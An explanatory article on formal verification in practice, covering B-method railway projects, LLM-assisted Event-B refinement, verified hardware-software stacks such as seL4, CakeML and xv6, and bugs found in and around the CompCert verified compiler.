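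A European project ran trains directly from a B model of the rules for Hybrid Level 3 of the European Train Control System (ETCS). Hybrid Level 3 divides each section of track where trackside equipment can detect a train into smaller virtual sections. Trains report their positions by radio, so one can follow another into the same physical section as long as they stay in different virtual ones. Thales and the University of Düsseldorf built the model and found over 50 problems in successive versions of the specification.

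There wasn't time to program a prototype, so in December 2017 ProB, a tool that can execute B models, ran the model live at a test site in Hitchin, England. It calculated the system's next state as real trains moved. According to Leuschel, the demonstration gave evidence that the rules were consistent and allowed the intended operation. A test run can't cover every case, but this one showed that trains could get through, which the safety obligations don't establish.

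### Requirements and misleading models

All the projects above relied on someone understanding what the system should do. Lecomte notes that a two- or three-line requirement may turn into a full page of mathematics, and that only specialists can judge whether the two agree. On one project, engineers proved a model of a USB device, then ran it and found that it did not follow the USB protocol, because one guard was too strict. This mistake does not violate the refinement obligations, since a stricter guard only removes behaviours.

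*The Atelier B Proof System and Its Improvements* (Lecomte, 2018) introduces B with an operation that sorts a table of ten numbers. The specification requires the resulting table to be in descending order. An implementation may use bubble sort or quicksort, but it may also fill the table with zeros, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the original numbers.

Running, or animating, a model is an easy way to notice such problems. Leuschel quotes Christophe Métayer, of the engineering company Systerel, as saying he found errors in every formal model that nobody had animated, including proved ones. ProB found axioms that contradicted each other in one fully proved model of a text-parsing algorithm.

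### Rules that users add

When the prover cannot complete a proof, an engineer using Atelier B may add a new mathematical rule. In one automatic train pilot with 23,000 proof obligations, the prover handled 83% by itself, and engineers added 3,000 rules to help with the rest. A wrong rule could let the prover accept a false refinement. A second, independent prover confirmed 85% of these rules. People proved the remaining 450 or so on paper, and others checked their work. The Roissy program needed 290 new rules, of which the second prover confirmed 243.

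The prover also needed checking. For Météor, outside experts examined it, and engineers built the second prover to validate most of its built-in rules. A committee proved the remaining rules by hand. Engineers then wrote a third, very small prover to check the second. CLEARSY has not changed the core of the main prover since 1998, because a change might break old proofs that customers need when they update their software. Lecomte puts the cost of redoing a proof at about €35, and a project can have tens of thousands of proofs.

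Those precautions did not prevent what Lecomte calls "a real failure". In a train pilot's model, a long list of values defined a constant that was TRUE or FALSE at each tick of a clock. By mistake, the list gave both values for the same tick. This made TRUE equal FALSE, and the prover could have used that to prove every obligation in the project. B normally requires proof that such a constant can exist, but the engineers had replaced that proof with an argument on paper. Lecomte wrote the argument and two colleagues read it without noticing the contradiction, which an independent assessor found.

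### Track data

Siemens wrote one general B model for its controllers and supplied a different track layout for each section of each line. The proofs therefore assume certain facts about the layout, such as that every switch has exactly one default position. If a real line's data violate an assumption, the proofs do not apply to that line.

Siemens had about 300 assumptions to check for the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Atelier B ran out of memory on about 80 of them because the tables were so large, and checking those by hand took one person about a month. Siemens then gave the same models to the Düsseldorf team behind ProB without mentioning that they contained errors. ProB reported four false statements. The team first suspected a bug in ProB, but these were exactly the errors Siemens had found by hand. ProB's check took 17 minutes, and later versions needed less than one.

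Leuschel and colleagues then used ProB on line 1 of the Paris metro, where it found 12 problems among 2,024 statements. On line 4 in São Paulo, it determined whether a property held after both Atelier B and manual checking had failed to do so, and it found errors that Siemens' existing process had missed.

The engineers took the data from the finished Ada code, not from the documents used to write it, so the check also covers mistakes made when entering the data. It can't detect that a switch is somewhere other than where the data places it. The engineers also had to decide how far to trust ProB, which at the time lacked the qualification needed for the highest level of railway safety. As one safeguard, ProB evaluates each statement and its negation separately, which exposes expressions that have no defined value. RATP later used ProB as the second of two tools run side by side.

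Leuschel and colleagues also found that Atelier B expands a definition by pasting in its text without brackets. If an engineer defines sm(x, y) as x + y, then sm(1, 1) × 2 becomes 1 + 1 × 2, which is 3, not the 4 the engineer may expect. A person reading the model could therefore be wrong about what the tool had proved.

### Translators and processors

The last proof in B is about a model, not the machine code that runs on the train, so the translator from B to Ada, the compiler or the processor could still introduce errors. For the Roissy shuttle, Siemens translated the B model into Ada with two separate translators and ran the software on its version of the Vital Coded Processor, a technique that lets a single processor detect its own errors.

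The scheme stores numbers in a form that most errors would make invalid. Suppose a computer stores every number multiplied by 97. The sum of two stored numbers is then also a multiple of 97. If a fault flips one bit of the result, the result changes by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 97, so a check detects the fault. The real scheme also gives each variable its own signature, computed in advance, so it can detect when the program reads the wrong variable or skips a step, even if the compiler caused the error. Some errors can still go undetected by chance, but designers can make the probability very small.

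CLEARSY later built a cheaper platform from two ordinary microcontrollers. One tool chain translates the B model into C and compiles it with a standard compiler, while another produces machine code by a separate route. Each microcontroller runs both versions, and the platform compares all four results. If one result differs, the faulty microcontroller restarts. Lecomte and colleagues stress that B alone can't bring software to the highest safety level, because the safety argument must also cover the hardware and how it can fail.

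When a project has no trusted tool to translate the model into a program, engineers have to test the program. For platform doors on line 13 of the Paris metro, the controller's safety certificate required engineers to enter the program through a graphical interface. Although they had proved the B model, they also tested the program they had entered.

None of these arrangements can correct an error in the model. If the designers had written "the first axle has left" instead of I = O and this had somehow passed the proof, four copies of the program would all turn the signal green once the first axle left.

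### Language models that propose the steps

Choosing the levels of refinement and finding the gluing invariants takes experience, which is one reason few industries outside the railways use B. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives this work to a language model. The system divides requirements written in ordinary language among several levels. At each level, the language model writes a gluing invariant first in words and then as a formula. ProB searches for counterexamples within chosen limits, and Rodin's provers try to prove the obligations. When a proof fails, the language model picks a repair from a fixed list, such as strengthening a guard or an invariant.

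In their main example, a program looks for the position of the smallest number in a list. The abstract machine just jumps to the right position j. The concrete machine examines the numbers one at a time, with i marking the next one to examine. The system proposed the gluing invariant that, during the search, j is the position of the smallest number examined so far:

if searching and 1 ≤ i ≤ n, then j ∈ {0, …, i − 1} and f(j) = min(f(0), …, f(i − 1)).

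When the search ends, i = n, so j is the position of the smallest number in the whole list, as the abstract machine requires.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 27 examples, including textbook developments by Abrial and some real systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. It proved 97.86% of all obligations in the final models and took 74 minutes per example on average. The rate for refinement obligations alone was lower:

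| Examples | Refinement obligations proved | Without the guidance on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 78% |
| Medium | 96% | 79% |
| Complex | 82% | 47% |
| All | 93% | 68% |

These are good results for a task that usually needs an expert, and newer language models may do better. But a refinement step, and anything that relies on it, remains unproved until all of its obligations are proved. An average example had 182 obligations, so even proving 97.86% of them leaves about four for a person to settle. The largest example had 24 requirements, far fewer than a metro controller has.

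The provers check what the language model writes, so a bad gluing invariant should normally lead to a failed proof. Wang and colleagues also replay every proof after each change to the Event-B model. But some of the permitted repairs add an axiom, and Event-B does not require a proof that axioms are true or even consistent. Others strengthen a guard, which can make a proof succeed by ruling out behaviour that users need. Someone still has to read the added axioms and run the Event-B model, as engineers had to do with the clock and the USB device.

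## Chains of proofs from specification to hardware

The B proofs for the Paris and Roissy trains leave the translator, the compiler and the processor to other safeguards. In a *verified stack*, people prove those layers correct too, so that each proof establishes what the one above it assumed:

- If the processor carries out every instruction as its instruction set defines it, the program gives the right output.
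- If the circuit behaves as its description defines, the processor carries out every instruction as its instruction set defines it.

Together, the two proofs show that if the circuit behaves as described, the program gives the right output. The *instruction set*, which lists a processor's instructions and their effects, is now a model in the middle of the stack, so nobody has to trust it. But the proofs fit together only if they use the same formal definition of it. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues warn that bugs arise when the developers of neighbouring layers make subtly different assumptions.

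### The CLI stack

Bevier, Hunt and Young (1987), in *Toward Verified Execution Environments*, argued that even verified source code left "a considerable assurance gap" between the specified system and the compiled code running on hardware. Two years later their group at Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI) published the first verified stack. It had a compiler for a small Pascal-like language, an assembler for the Piton language, and a gate-level design for the FM8502 processor. There was also a simple operating system kernel. The group checked all the proofs with one theorem prover, Nqthm.

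According to UT Austin's *Special Issue on System Verification*, nobody could build the FM8502 because its design didn't suit commercial fabrication tools. One problem was that single gates had to drive unrealistically many others. In 1991, Warren Hunt and Bishop Brock designed and verified a replacement, the FM9001, which the chip maker LSI Logic fabricated. J Moore then changed the assembler to produce FM9001 code and redid its proof, so the rest of the stack could run on a real chip.

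Matthew Wilding wrote and verified a Nim-playing program for the stack. Nobody had tested the chip, the assembler or the program in the usual way, and Wilding reports that each worked the first time. That is encouraging, but the program was small. Moore later called the stack's high-level languages "too simple to be of practical use", partly because they had no input or output.

The stack removed the compiler, the assembler and the instruction set from the trusted computing base, but added the unverified translation of the circuit from the group's own hardware language into LSI Logic's format.

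### seL4 from specification to binary

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and lets programs communicate. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that the C code refines an abstract specification, with an executable specification in between.

The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how the three differ. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run. The executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype written in Haskell, requires it to search queues in order of priority. The C code follows the same rule but stores the queues using pointers and arrays. Each lower level removes choices or changes how the kernel stores data, as in the railway example.

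| Refinement proof | Size of the lower model | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract to executable specification | 13,000 lines | 110,000 | 8 |
| Executable specification to C | 8,700 lines | 55,000 | 3 |

The team spent about nine more person-years on tools and libraries. The upper proof took more effort because it included about 150 invariants, for example that each kernel pointer refers to an object of the right type. The proof about the C code could rely on these invariants.

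In 2009 the team still had to assume that the compiler was correct. One solution is to prove a compiler correct for every program, as Xavier Leroy did with CompCert. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein instead used *translation validation*, which checks one compiled program against its source. For example, if a C function returns 8 × x, the compiler may produce an instruction that shifts x left by three bits. A logic solver can confirm that the two agree for every 32-bit x, and the check doesn't depend on why the compiler used a shift.

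For the whole kernel, one tool translates the C code into a simple graph language, and another derives a second graph in that language from the machine code and a formal model of the processor. The solvers then compare the graphs function by function. For loops, the tool must also find points where the two versions correspond and prove by induction that they continue to correspond. If the compiler made a mistake, the comparison fails for that binary. The kernel's developers must repeat the check whenever they recompile, but it runs automatically.

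This removed the compiler and linker from the trusted computing base but added the validation tools, including the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR. According to the project, these solvers provide less assurance than the proof assistants used elsewhere in the chain.

### What seL4 still assumes

The seL4 project keeps a public list, *What the Proofs Assume*. Its main entries are:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware.
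- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines that bring the kernel into its first consistent state. The team once proved an earlier version correct down to an executable specification, but not the current C code.
- **Caches and address translation.** The assembly code must manage the processor's caches and its translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a store of recent address translations, so that neither affects what the kernel does.
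- **Virtual memory.** The model assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The team has proved conditions that justify this, but the proof assistant can't tell whether it thought of all of them.
- **Devices.** Some devices write to memory directly, bypassing the processor. They must be absent or behave properly, so their drivers need separate verification.
- **Hardware.** The processor must match the formal model, and its owner must run it within its operating limits.

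The project also assumes that higher-order logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly, but it considers the assumptions above much more likely to be wrong.

A list of assumptions is useful only if it is complete. The proof assistant enforces this for the C code. A contributor to the seL4 forum thread *Which code is verified?* explains that the proof starts from every entry point of the kernel and fails unless every function the kernel can call from there has either a proof or an explicit assumption. No such check exists for the hardware, so someone has to think of everything that might matter.

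### Spectre and time protection

seL4 also has a proof of confidentiality, which shows that one program can't learn another's secrets through the kernel unless the system's configuration allows it. The refinement paradox described earlier was an obstacle here, so the team first had to remove choices from the abstract specification that a lower level could have resolved using a secret.

The proof covers information stored in the kernel but doesn't cover timing. Researchers disclosed an especially serious family of timing leaks, called Spectre, in January 2018. Suppose a program contains this code:

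if i < n, then read b[64 × a[i]]

A processor that is waiting for n often predicts that the test will succeed and goes ahead with the reads. If i is too large, a[i] may be a secret byte from elsewhere in memory. When n arrives and the test fails, the processor discards the results, and its registers and memory look as if the reads had never happened. But the second read has brought one part of b into the cache, and which part depends on the secret. An attacker can find out which by timing later reads, because data in the cache arrives sooner.

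Spectre doesn't contradict seL4's proof of functional correctness, because every instruction still has the effect that the instruction set defines. It doesn't contradict the confidentiality proof either, because the processor model contains no cache contents or timings for an attacker to observe. The project says the confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, and adds, "We know this not to be the case." The processor model is therefore a sound abstraction for functional correctness but not for secrecy.

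In 2019, Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues added *time protection* to an experimental version of seL4. When the processor switches between programs that must not share secrets, the kernel resets small components such as first-level caches and branch predictors. It also gives each program its own part of the larger caches and makes every switch take the same time. This stops one program from reading the traces another has left, including those left by Spectre attacks. It doesn't protect secrets from untrusted code running inside the same program.

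In 2023, Robert Sison, Scott Buckley and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that these measures work. Manufacturers rarely publish the exact time each instruction takes, so they let that time depend in any way on the hardware components a program can affect, and required the kernel to be able to reset or divide each one. One program's timing then can't depend on another's activity, except through permitted communication. The proof covers a generic model of an operating system, not seL4's code, and real processors don't always provide a way to reset every component.

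### CakeML on the Silver processor

seL4's proofs stop at machine instructions. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, went further down by designing a simple processor, Silver, and connecting it to CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. They proved everything in one proof assistant, HOL.

One of their examples is a program that counts words. The chain has five levels: a mathematical definition of the word count, a CakeML program, Silver machine code, a circuit that they described as a function in HOL, and the same circuit in Verilog, a standard language for designing hardware. The theorem that joins them assumes that:

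- the input is no larger than about 5 MB,
- memory starts with the right program, system-call code and input, and
- the memory chip and other outside hardware respond as a formal description requires.

Under these conditions, the Verilog circuit eventually halts and stays halted. If the program reports success, its output is the correct word count. If it runs out of memory, it may have printed only the beginning of the output.

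An instruction takes several clock cycles, so the processor proof matches any number of instructions with some number of cycles. This is a simulation in which the circuit takes extra steps. The proof gives no information about the circuit's state halfway through an instruction, and the team needed a separate proof that nothing visible changes after the program has halted. It also sets no limit on how many cycles the instructions take. The circuit model assumes that all parts change together on each clock tick and that every wire carries exactly 0 or 1.

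The same method works for larger programs, including the CakeML compiler. Compiling a one-line program took about four hours on Silver, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor.

Earlier CakeML programs depended on an operating system, on formal models of ARM or Intel processors, and on the match between those models and real chips. The new theorem depends instead on the team's definition of Verilog, on a small program that prints the circuit as text, and on Vivado, a commercial tool that turns the text into settings for a reconfigurable chip. The team also wrote unverified Verilog to connect the processor to its surroundings. Their laboratory setup still involved an operating system, because a second processor running Linux loaded the memory and handled the output, but Lööw and colleagues say it would take little effort to do without one.

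Replacing assumptions with proofs also exposed mistakes in the assumptions. The old compiler theorem contained contradictory requirements about address alignment in memory. No machine could satisfy them, so the theorem applied to no machine, much like the train pilot's model in which TRUE equalled FALSE. Nobody noticed the contradiction until the team tried to prove that Silver met the requirements.

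The team found another problem when the first programs they ran stopped immediately because the memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong. The old theorem allowed this because it treated a failed start-up check as running out of memory. The team changed the compiler so that its start-up code no longer fails this way.

### Bedrock2 and Kami

Erbsen and colleagues criticised earlier stacks for inventing simplified instruction sets and using unrealistic input and output. Their system uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that commercial chips also use, and switches a light bulb on and off in response to commands from a network. They wrote the software in Bedrock2, a language similar to C, and the processor in Kami, a language for describing and verifying hardware in the proof assistant Coq.

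Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter (2020) report in *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* that they began with a working system made from ordinary parts. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions inside Coq, and checked that each new version worked with the ordinary version of the other.

The theorem joins four levels: a specification of input and output, the Bedrock2 program with its device drivers, RISC-V machine code and the Kami processor. It guarantees that, at any moment, the values the processor has read from and written to its devices form the beginning of a sequence that the specification allows, such as receiving a valid command and then setting the bulb accordingly. This is a safety property, so a processor that never did anything would also satisfy it.

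The proof does not cover the network card, which appears only as values that the processor reads and writes. An auditor therefore has to know from the card's manual which values mean that a packet has arrived. Below the processor, the proof stops at the Kami description, which unverified tools turn into a circuit. The Silver proof goes further, continuing to Verilog.

Later work extended this stack in several directions, but most of it stopped at machine code. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, verified a server that flips one bit when it receives a properly authenticated message. Their specification includes network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves. They also proved a limit on how much memory the server uses. In another project, Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala verified code that multiplies numbers on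 processors that have no multiply instruction, including a part handwritten in assembly.

*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) proves that the Bedrock2 compiler preserves "constant time". A cryptographic program has this property if secrets affect neither which instructions it executes nor which memory addresses it uses. The proof extends down to RISC-V machine code and leaves the processor for future work, so a processor that executes instructions speculatively could still leak secrets.

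### A Unix kernel on a detailed processor model

Another way to shorten seL4's list is to keep the proof at the level of machine instructions but use a much more detailed model of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, did this for xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching. Their model has eight processor cores, address translation, interrupts, a disk that writes to memory directly, and power failures. They took the model of each core from RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, and built the rest themselves.

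The proof is about the kernel's binary file, so it needs no separate step for the compiler. It also covers the boot code, the assembly code, the TLB and the disk's access to memory, all of which must be assumed correct in seL4's proof. The top-level theorem describes what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the only possible response is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

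Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the structure of the xv6 proof, and AI agents wrote nearly all of its text, about 1.6 million lines. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions. seL4's first proof took far more effort, roughly 20 person-years, though its team had to develop many of its methods along the way. The xv6 theorem is also weaker in some ways, since it covers neither confidentiality nor progress.

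A more detailed machine model adds to what must be trusted. To understand exactly what the console theorem means, an auditor has to read 4,627 lines of definitions written for the project and 21,212 lines of the RISC-V model. The kernel has only 6,657 lines. However, many projects can share the work of checking the RISC-V model, and only 1,591 lines of the project's definitions describe what the console may show. The rest cover memory, devices and the starting contents of the disk.

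Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the RISC-V model when they couldn't prove that the kernel managed memory correctly. In certain circumstances, the model allowed one core to restore an address translation that another had just removed. This extra behaviour made the proof fail, but a behaviour missing from the model could have gone unnoticed.

They ran 77 tests on the model to look for such omissions and compared the results with those from an emulator and two other RISC-V implementations. They found 35 discrepancies. One was that their model always handled disk requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. They corrected the disk model and revised the proof. Some known differences remain, including the size and layout of the TLB, which are fixed in the RISC-V model but may vary among real processors.

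### Where the stacks stop

| Stack | Levels joined | Lowest-level model | Trusted below or beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLI, with the FM9001 | 4 | Circuit of gates | Translation into the chip maker's format |
| seL4, on some processors | 4 | Machine instructions | Processor, boot code, assembly code, caches, devices |
| CakeML on Silver | 5 | Verilog circuit with an ideal clock | Vivado, memory chip, connecting circuitry |
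| Bedrock2 light bulb | 4 | Processor described in Kami | Translation into a circuit, network card |
| Cryptographic server | 3 | RISC-V machine code | Processor and network hardware |
| xv6 | 3 | RISC-V cores, memory and devices | Match between these models and real hardware |

A longer chain does not always remove more assumptions. Silver's proof reaches a lower level than xv6's, but the programs on Silver run one at a time without an operating system. Nobody has joined a kernel proof as broad as xv6's to a processor proof as deep as Silver's.

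CHERIoT-Ibex is an open-source Microsoft processor with built-in memory protection. According to Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge proved that its circuit matches a formal specification of its instructions. They used a commercial tool, Cadence Jasper, which must therefore be trusted. *Rigorous Hardware Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025) describes a planned full stack for the same instruction set, with proofs for both a processor and a small operating system.

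One recent project extended its chain to a design ready for manufacture. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a verified compiler, a small system for running several tasks, and a chip design, which its developers put together in seven days. The design has 902 flip-flops, the circuit elements that each store one bit. Of these, 288 came from definitions that the proof assistant Lean had checked. The other 614, about two thirds of the chip's stored state, came from circuit descriptions that AI agents wrote directly.

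## Bugs found in verified compilers

A compiler turns source code into instructions a processor can run. In refinement terms, the source program is the abstract model and the compiled program the concrete one. CompCert, Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler, comes with a proof that this refinement holds for the programs it compiles. Researchers have tested CompCert heavily, and almost all the bugs they found were in unproved code or in assumptions the proof relied on.

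### CompCert's theorem

Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, defines correctness as follows. If the compiler produces code C from a source program S without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behaviour, then

Obs(C) ⊆ Obs(S).

Undefined behaviour includes reading outside an array and dividing by zero. An observer sees the program's input and output, its accesses to "volatile" variables (which may be hardware devices), and whether and how it ends, but not its running time or memory use.

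The compiled program may have fewer behaviours than the source. For example, C lets either function in f() + g() run first, and the compiler can choose. The compiler may also refuse to compile a program. Leroy points out that a compiler that always failed would satisfy the theorem, so people have to test whether a compiler accepts the programs they need.

CompCert's manual divides the current proof into 15 parts, one for each compiler pass. Each pass translates the program into a lower-level language, makes it faster, or does both. There are eight intermediate languages between C and assembly. Because refinement composes, the 15 proofs together give the theorem for the whole compiler.

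Each proof is a simulation in the opposite direction to the forward simulations described earlier. It shows that the program after the pass (the concrete model) can match every step of the program before it (the abstract model). This direction is usually easier to prove, and it is enough when the compiled program is deterministic. If the source program S has a behaviour B without errors, the simulation shows that the compiled program C has B too. C can behave in only one way for given inputs, so S allows everything C does.

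Leroy's main example is register allocation. A program may use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers, so the compiler lets variables share a register when the program never needs them at the same time. If a program computes and prints a, then computes and prints b, both can use the same register. Leroy's relation requires a variable to equal its register only while the variable is *live*, meaning that the program may still read its current value. This relation holds after every step, whereas one that covered every variable at all times would fail once b overwrote a.

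Finding a good assignment of registers is hard, so CompCert leaves the search to unproved code. A small proved program then checks that variables live at the same time have different registers, and compilation stops if they don't. All of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and about three quarters of those lines were proof.

CompCert's theorem covers the translation from a syntax tree, the compiler's internal representation of the source program, to a data structure that describes assembly code. Unproved code helps turn the source text into that tree and prints the assembly code as text. An assembler and linker that aren't part of CompCert then produce the executable. According to the manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms have proofs.

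### Testing with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the number each version printed at the end. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

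The comparison works only if the program has a single correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, on which compilers may legitimately differ. Csmith avoids them by analysing the program while generating it and by adding checks. For example, it tracks which variables each pointer may refer to and wraps arithmetic in functions that prevent overflow.

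Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert was among them. Version 1.6 compiled this function incorrectly:

int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }

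CompCert miscompiled a C function that compares −1 with `1 && x`. That expression is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in unproved code that ran before the verified passes. Leroy then extended the proof to cover the conversions between integer types that had caused such bugs.

Two more bugs were in the code CompCert generated for PowerPC processors. For functions that needed a lot of memory, it produced instructions with offsets such as −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for the offset, which can't go below −32,768. CompCert's model of the processor omitted this limit, so the proof accepted the instructions. The assembler rejected them, and no wrong program resulted.

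After these repairs, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding another case of wrong code. They never found in it the optimisation bugs that they had found in every other compiler. This is good evidence that the proof works where it applies. The evidence doesn't cover all of C, because Csmith's programs had no floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or dynamically allocated memory.

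Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, which could replace function calls with the functions' contents. Neither run revealed a mistranslation by CompCert. GCC and Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, did almost as well, with one error by GCC in the first run. However, Regehr had turned off their optimisations, and at that setting they produce slower code than CompCert. In a reply, Leroy wrote that Csmith had also found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. The theorem permits such failures, but users still want them fixed.

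### Errors outside the proved passes

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, looked for everything that could make CompCert, or two modified versions of it, produce wrong code despite its proof. Their examples come from each stage between the source text and the processor.

One bug was in the code that interprets the source text. In one short program, t names an array of three characters outside the main function and an array of four inside it. Right after the inner t, on the same line, the program declares another array, s, with length sizeof(t).

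Under the rules of C, the t in sizeof(t) refers to the inner array, so s should have four elements. CompCert used the outer array and gave s three elements. The proved passes then correctly translated the program with this wrong size.

Another bug was in the code that prints assembly instructions. A *fused multiply-add* computes a × b + c in one instruction. CompCert chose the right instruction but, in some cases, printed its operands in the wrong order. Swapping b and c would turn 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 into 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. The assembler accepted the text because it was a valid instruction. The bug lasted because CompCert used these instructions only when a programmer explicitly asked for one. CompCert-KVX, a fork for Kalray's KVX processor, printed "and" for the rare instruction "nand", whose result is the opposite. Tests with random programs exposed that mistake.

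The most widespread bug was in copying blocks of memory. CompCert treats such a copy as a single *pseudo-instruction* until the proved passes have finished. Unproved code then expands it into real instructions that load and store the data. That code must test whether the registers it was given overlap, and on four processor families (ARM, AArch64, PowerPC and RISC-V) the test was wrong. Programs compiled, assembled and linked without any warning, but contained incorrect code.

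These bugs are ordinary programming mistakes in code that has no proof. Monniaux and Boulmé found that most of CompCert's bugs were in the final stage, where the compiler expands and prints instructions. They blame tedious code with many cases and the lack of systematic tests for each case.

### Valid proofs about a false model

Expanding a pseudo-instruction often requires scratch registers for intermediate results. CompCert's formal model of assembly code therefore lists which registers each pseudo-instruction may overwrite. Some of these lists were incomplete for ARM, AArch64 and RISC-V. For example, some expansions overwrote the register holding the *return address*, where the program continues when the current function ends, but the model left that register unchanged.

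Monniaux and Boulmé think these errors never produced wrong code, because CompCert kept nothing important in the affected registers. But many compilers save time by not saving the return address in functions that call no other functions. If someone had added this optimisation for AArch64 or RISC-V, they could have proved it correct in CompCert's model, but on a real processor a function containing one of those pseudo-instructions would have lost its return address.

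The KVX fork had a similar error. The KVX processor can load a value from memory speculatively, before it is clear whether the program needs it. If the address is invalid, the processor returns 0 instead of stopping the program. The fork's developers put this rule into their model, but the model treated some addresses as invalid that the processor accepts. In CompCert, an address just past the end of a block of memory is invalid. The processor checks only whole pages of memory, so it may return whatever the program has stored there. An optimisation that relied on the result being 0 could have had a valid proof and still given the wrong answer.

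These two errors matter most for judging refinement proofs, because more careful proofs would not have prevented them. The proofs were valid, but the model omitted things that the real code or processor could do, so it wasn't a sound abstraction. Testing the compiler's output might not have revealed the errors either, since that output was still correct. The developers fixed the speculative load by replacing 0 in the model with "undefined", which stands for any value. This added behaviours to the model and made it sound again, but ruled out optimisations that depended on the 0.

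A false assumption produced wrong code in CompCert 2.4. Compiled code could call a helper function to convert a floating-point number to a 64-bit integer, and the compiler's proof included an axiom that the helper was correct. Researchers at Seoul National University noticed that the axiom was false if the user's program defined a function with the helper's name. When they defined one that always returned 3, the compiled program converted 5.0 to 3.

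The Seoul researchers found another bug in the same version of CompCert while extending the proof to programs made from several files. In their example, one file sets x to 1 and then writes 0 through a pointer that a second file has set to point to x. The program should then print x + x as 0, but it printed 2 because the compiler assumed the write couldn't affect x. The optimisation had a proof, but at the time the theorem covered only programs compiled as a single unit. Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that none of CompCert's known problems were in its verified parts. The two bugs from Seoul fit that conclusion only if "verified" means covered by the theorem and excludes the theorem's axioms.

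In 2022, CompCert's model still included at least one questionable assumption, that a program's requests for memory always succeed. In theory, a proved optimisation could therefore delete a program's check for running out of memory, although Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that did.

### From Coq to a running compiler

Leroy wrote the verified parts of CompCert in Coq's programming language. Coq's *extraction* tool translates them into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler turns the result into an executable. Neither step has a proof, so both belong to CompCert's trusted computing base.

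Extraction can go wrong when Coq code calls functions written in OCaml. In Coq, a function always returns the same result for the same arguments, but an OCaml function might not. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of an OCaml function that returns the number of times it has been called. One can prove in Coq that two successive calls give equal results, but in the extracted program they give different ones. CompCert calls OCaml functions for tasks such as register allocation. The mismatch could cause harm only if CompCert called such a function twice with the same arguments and relied on getting the same answer, which Monniaux and Boulmé consider unlikely.

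*Œuf* (Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues, 2018) replaced extraction with a verified compiler from a small part of Coq's language to assembly code. It first converts a Coq function into a syntax tree. This conversion doesn't have to be trusted, because Coq then checks a proof that the tree means the same as the original function. Œuf translates the tree into one of CompCert's intermediate languages, which CompCert compiles to assembly. The user also needs a *shim*, C code that reads input and prints output, since pure Coq functions can do neither. Œuf's theorem describes exactly how the shim and the compiled function exchange data, so users can verify the shim too.

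Mullen and colleagues used Œuf to build a program that computes SHA-256 checksums. They still had to produce the Œuf compiler itself by extraction, partly because it contains CompCert's unproved OCaml code.

Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no extraction bug that had made CompCert produce wrong code. The Coq proof checker has had about one critical bug a year, but they think it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally trigger one and prove a false theorem about a compiler without noticing. They argue that academics give extraction and axioms much attention but neglect the instruction printers and processor models, where the bugs were.

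### Repairs

Developers have since proved or checked more of the path from source text to executable.

| Part of the compiler | Repair | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | Verified parser (2014) and type checker (2015) | Preprocessing and the simplifications made before type-checking |
| Programs in several files | Theorem extended to separate compilation (2016) | The external linker |
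| Bit fields, which pack small values into one word | Moved into the proved passes (2021) | The formal definition of C |
| Assembling for x86 | CompCertELF, a verified assembler (2020) | The model of x86 |
| Assembling and linking | Valex, which compares the executable with CompCert's internal assembly code | Valex |
| Copying memory | Proved expansion in a fork (2026) | Translation of the smallest copies into instructions |

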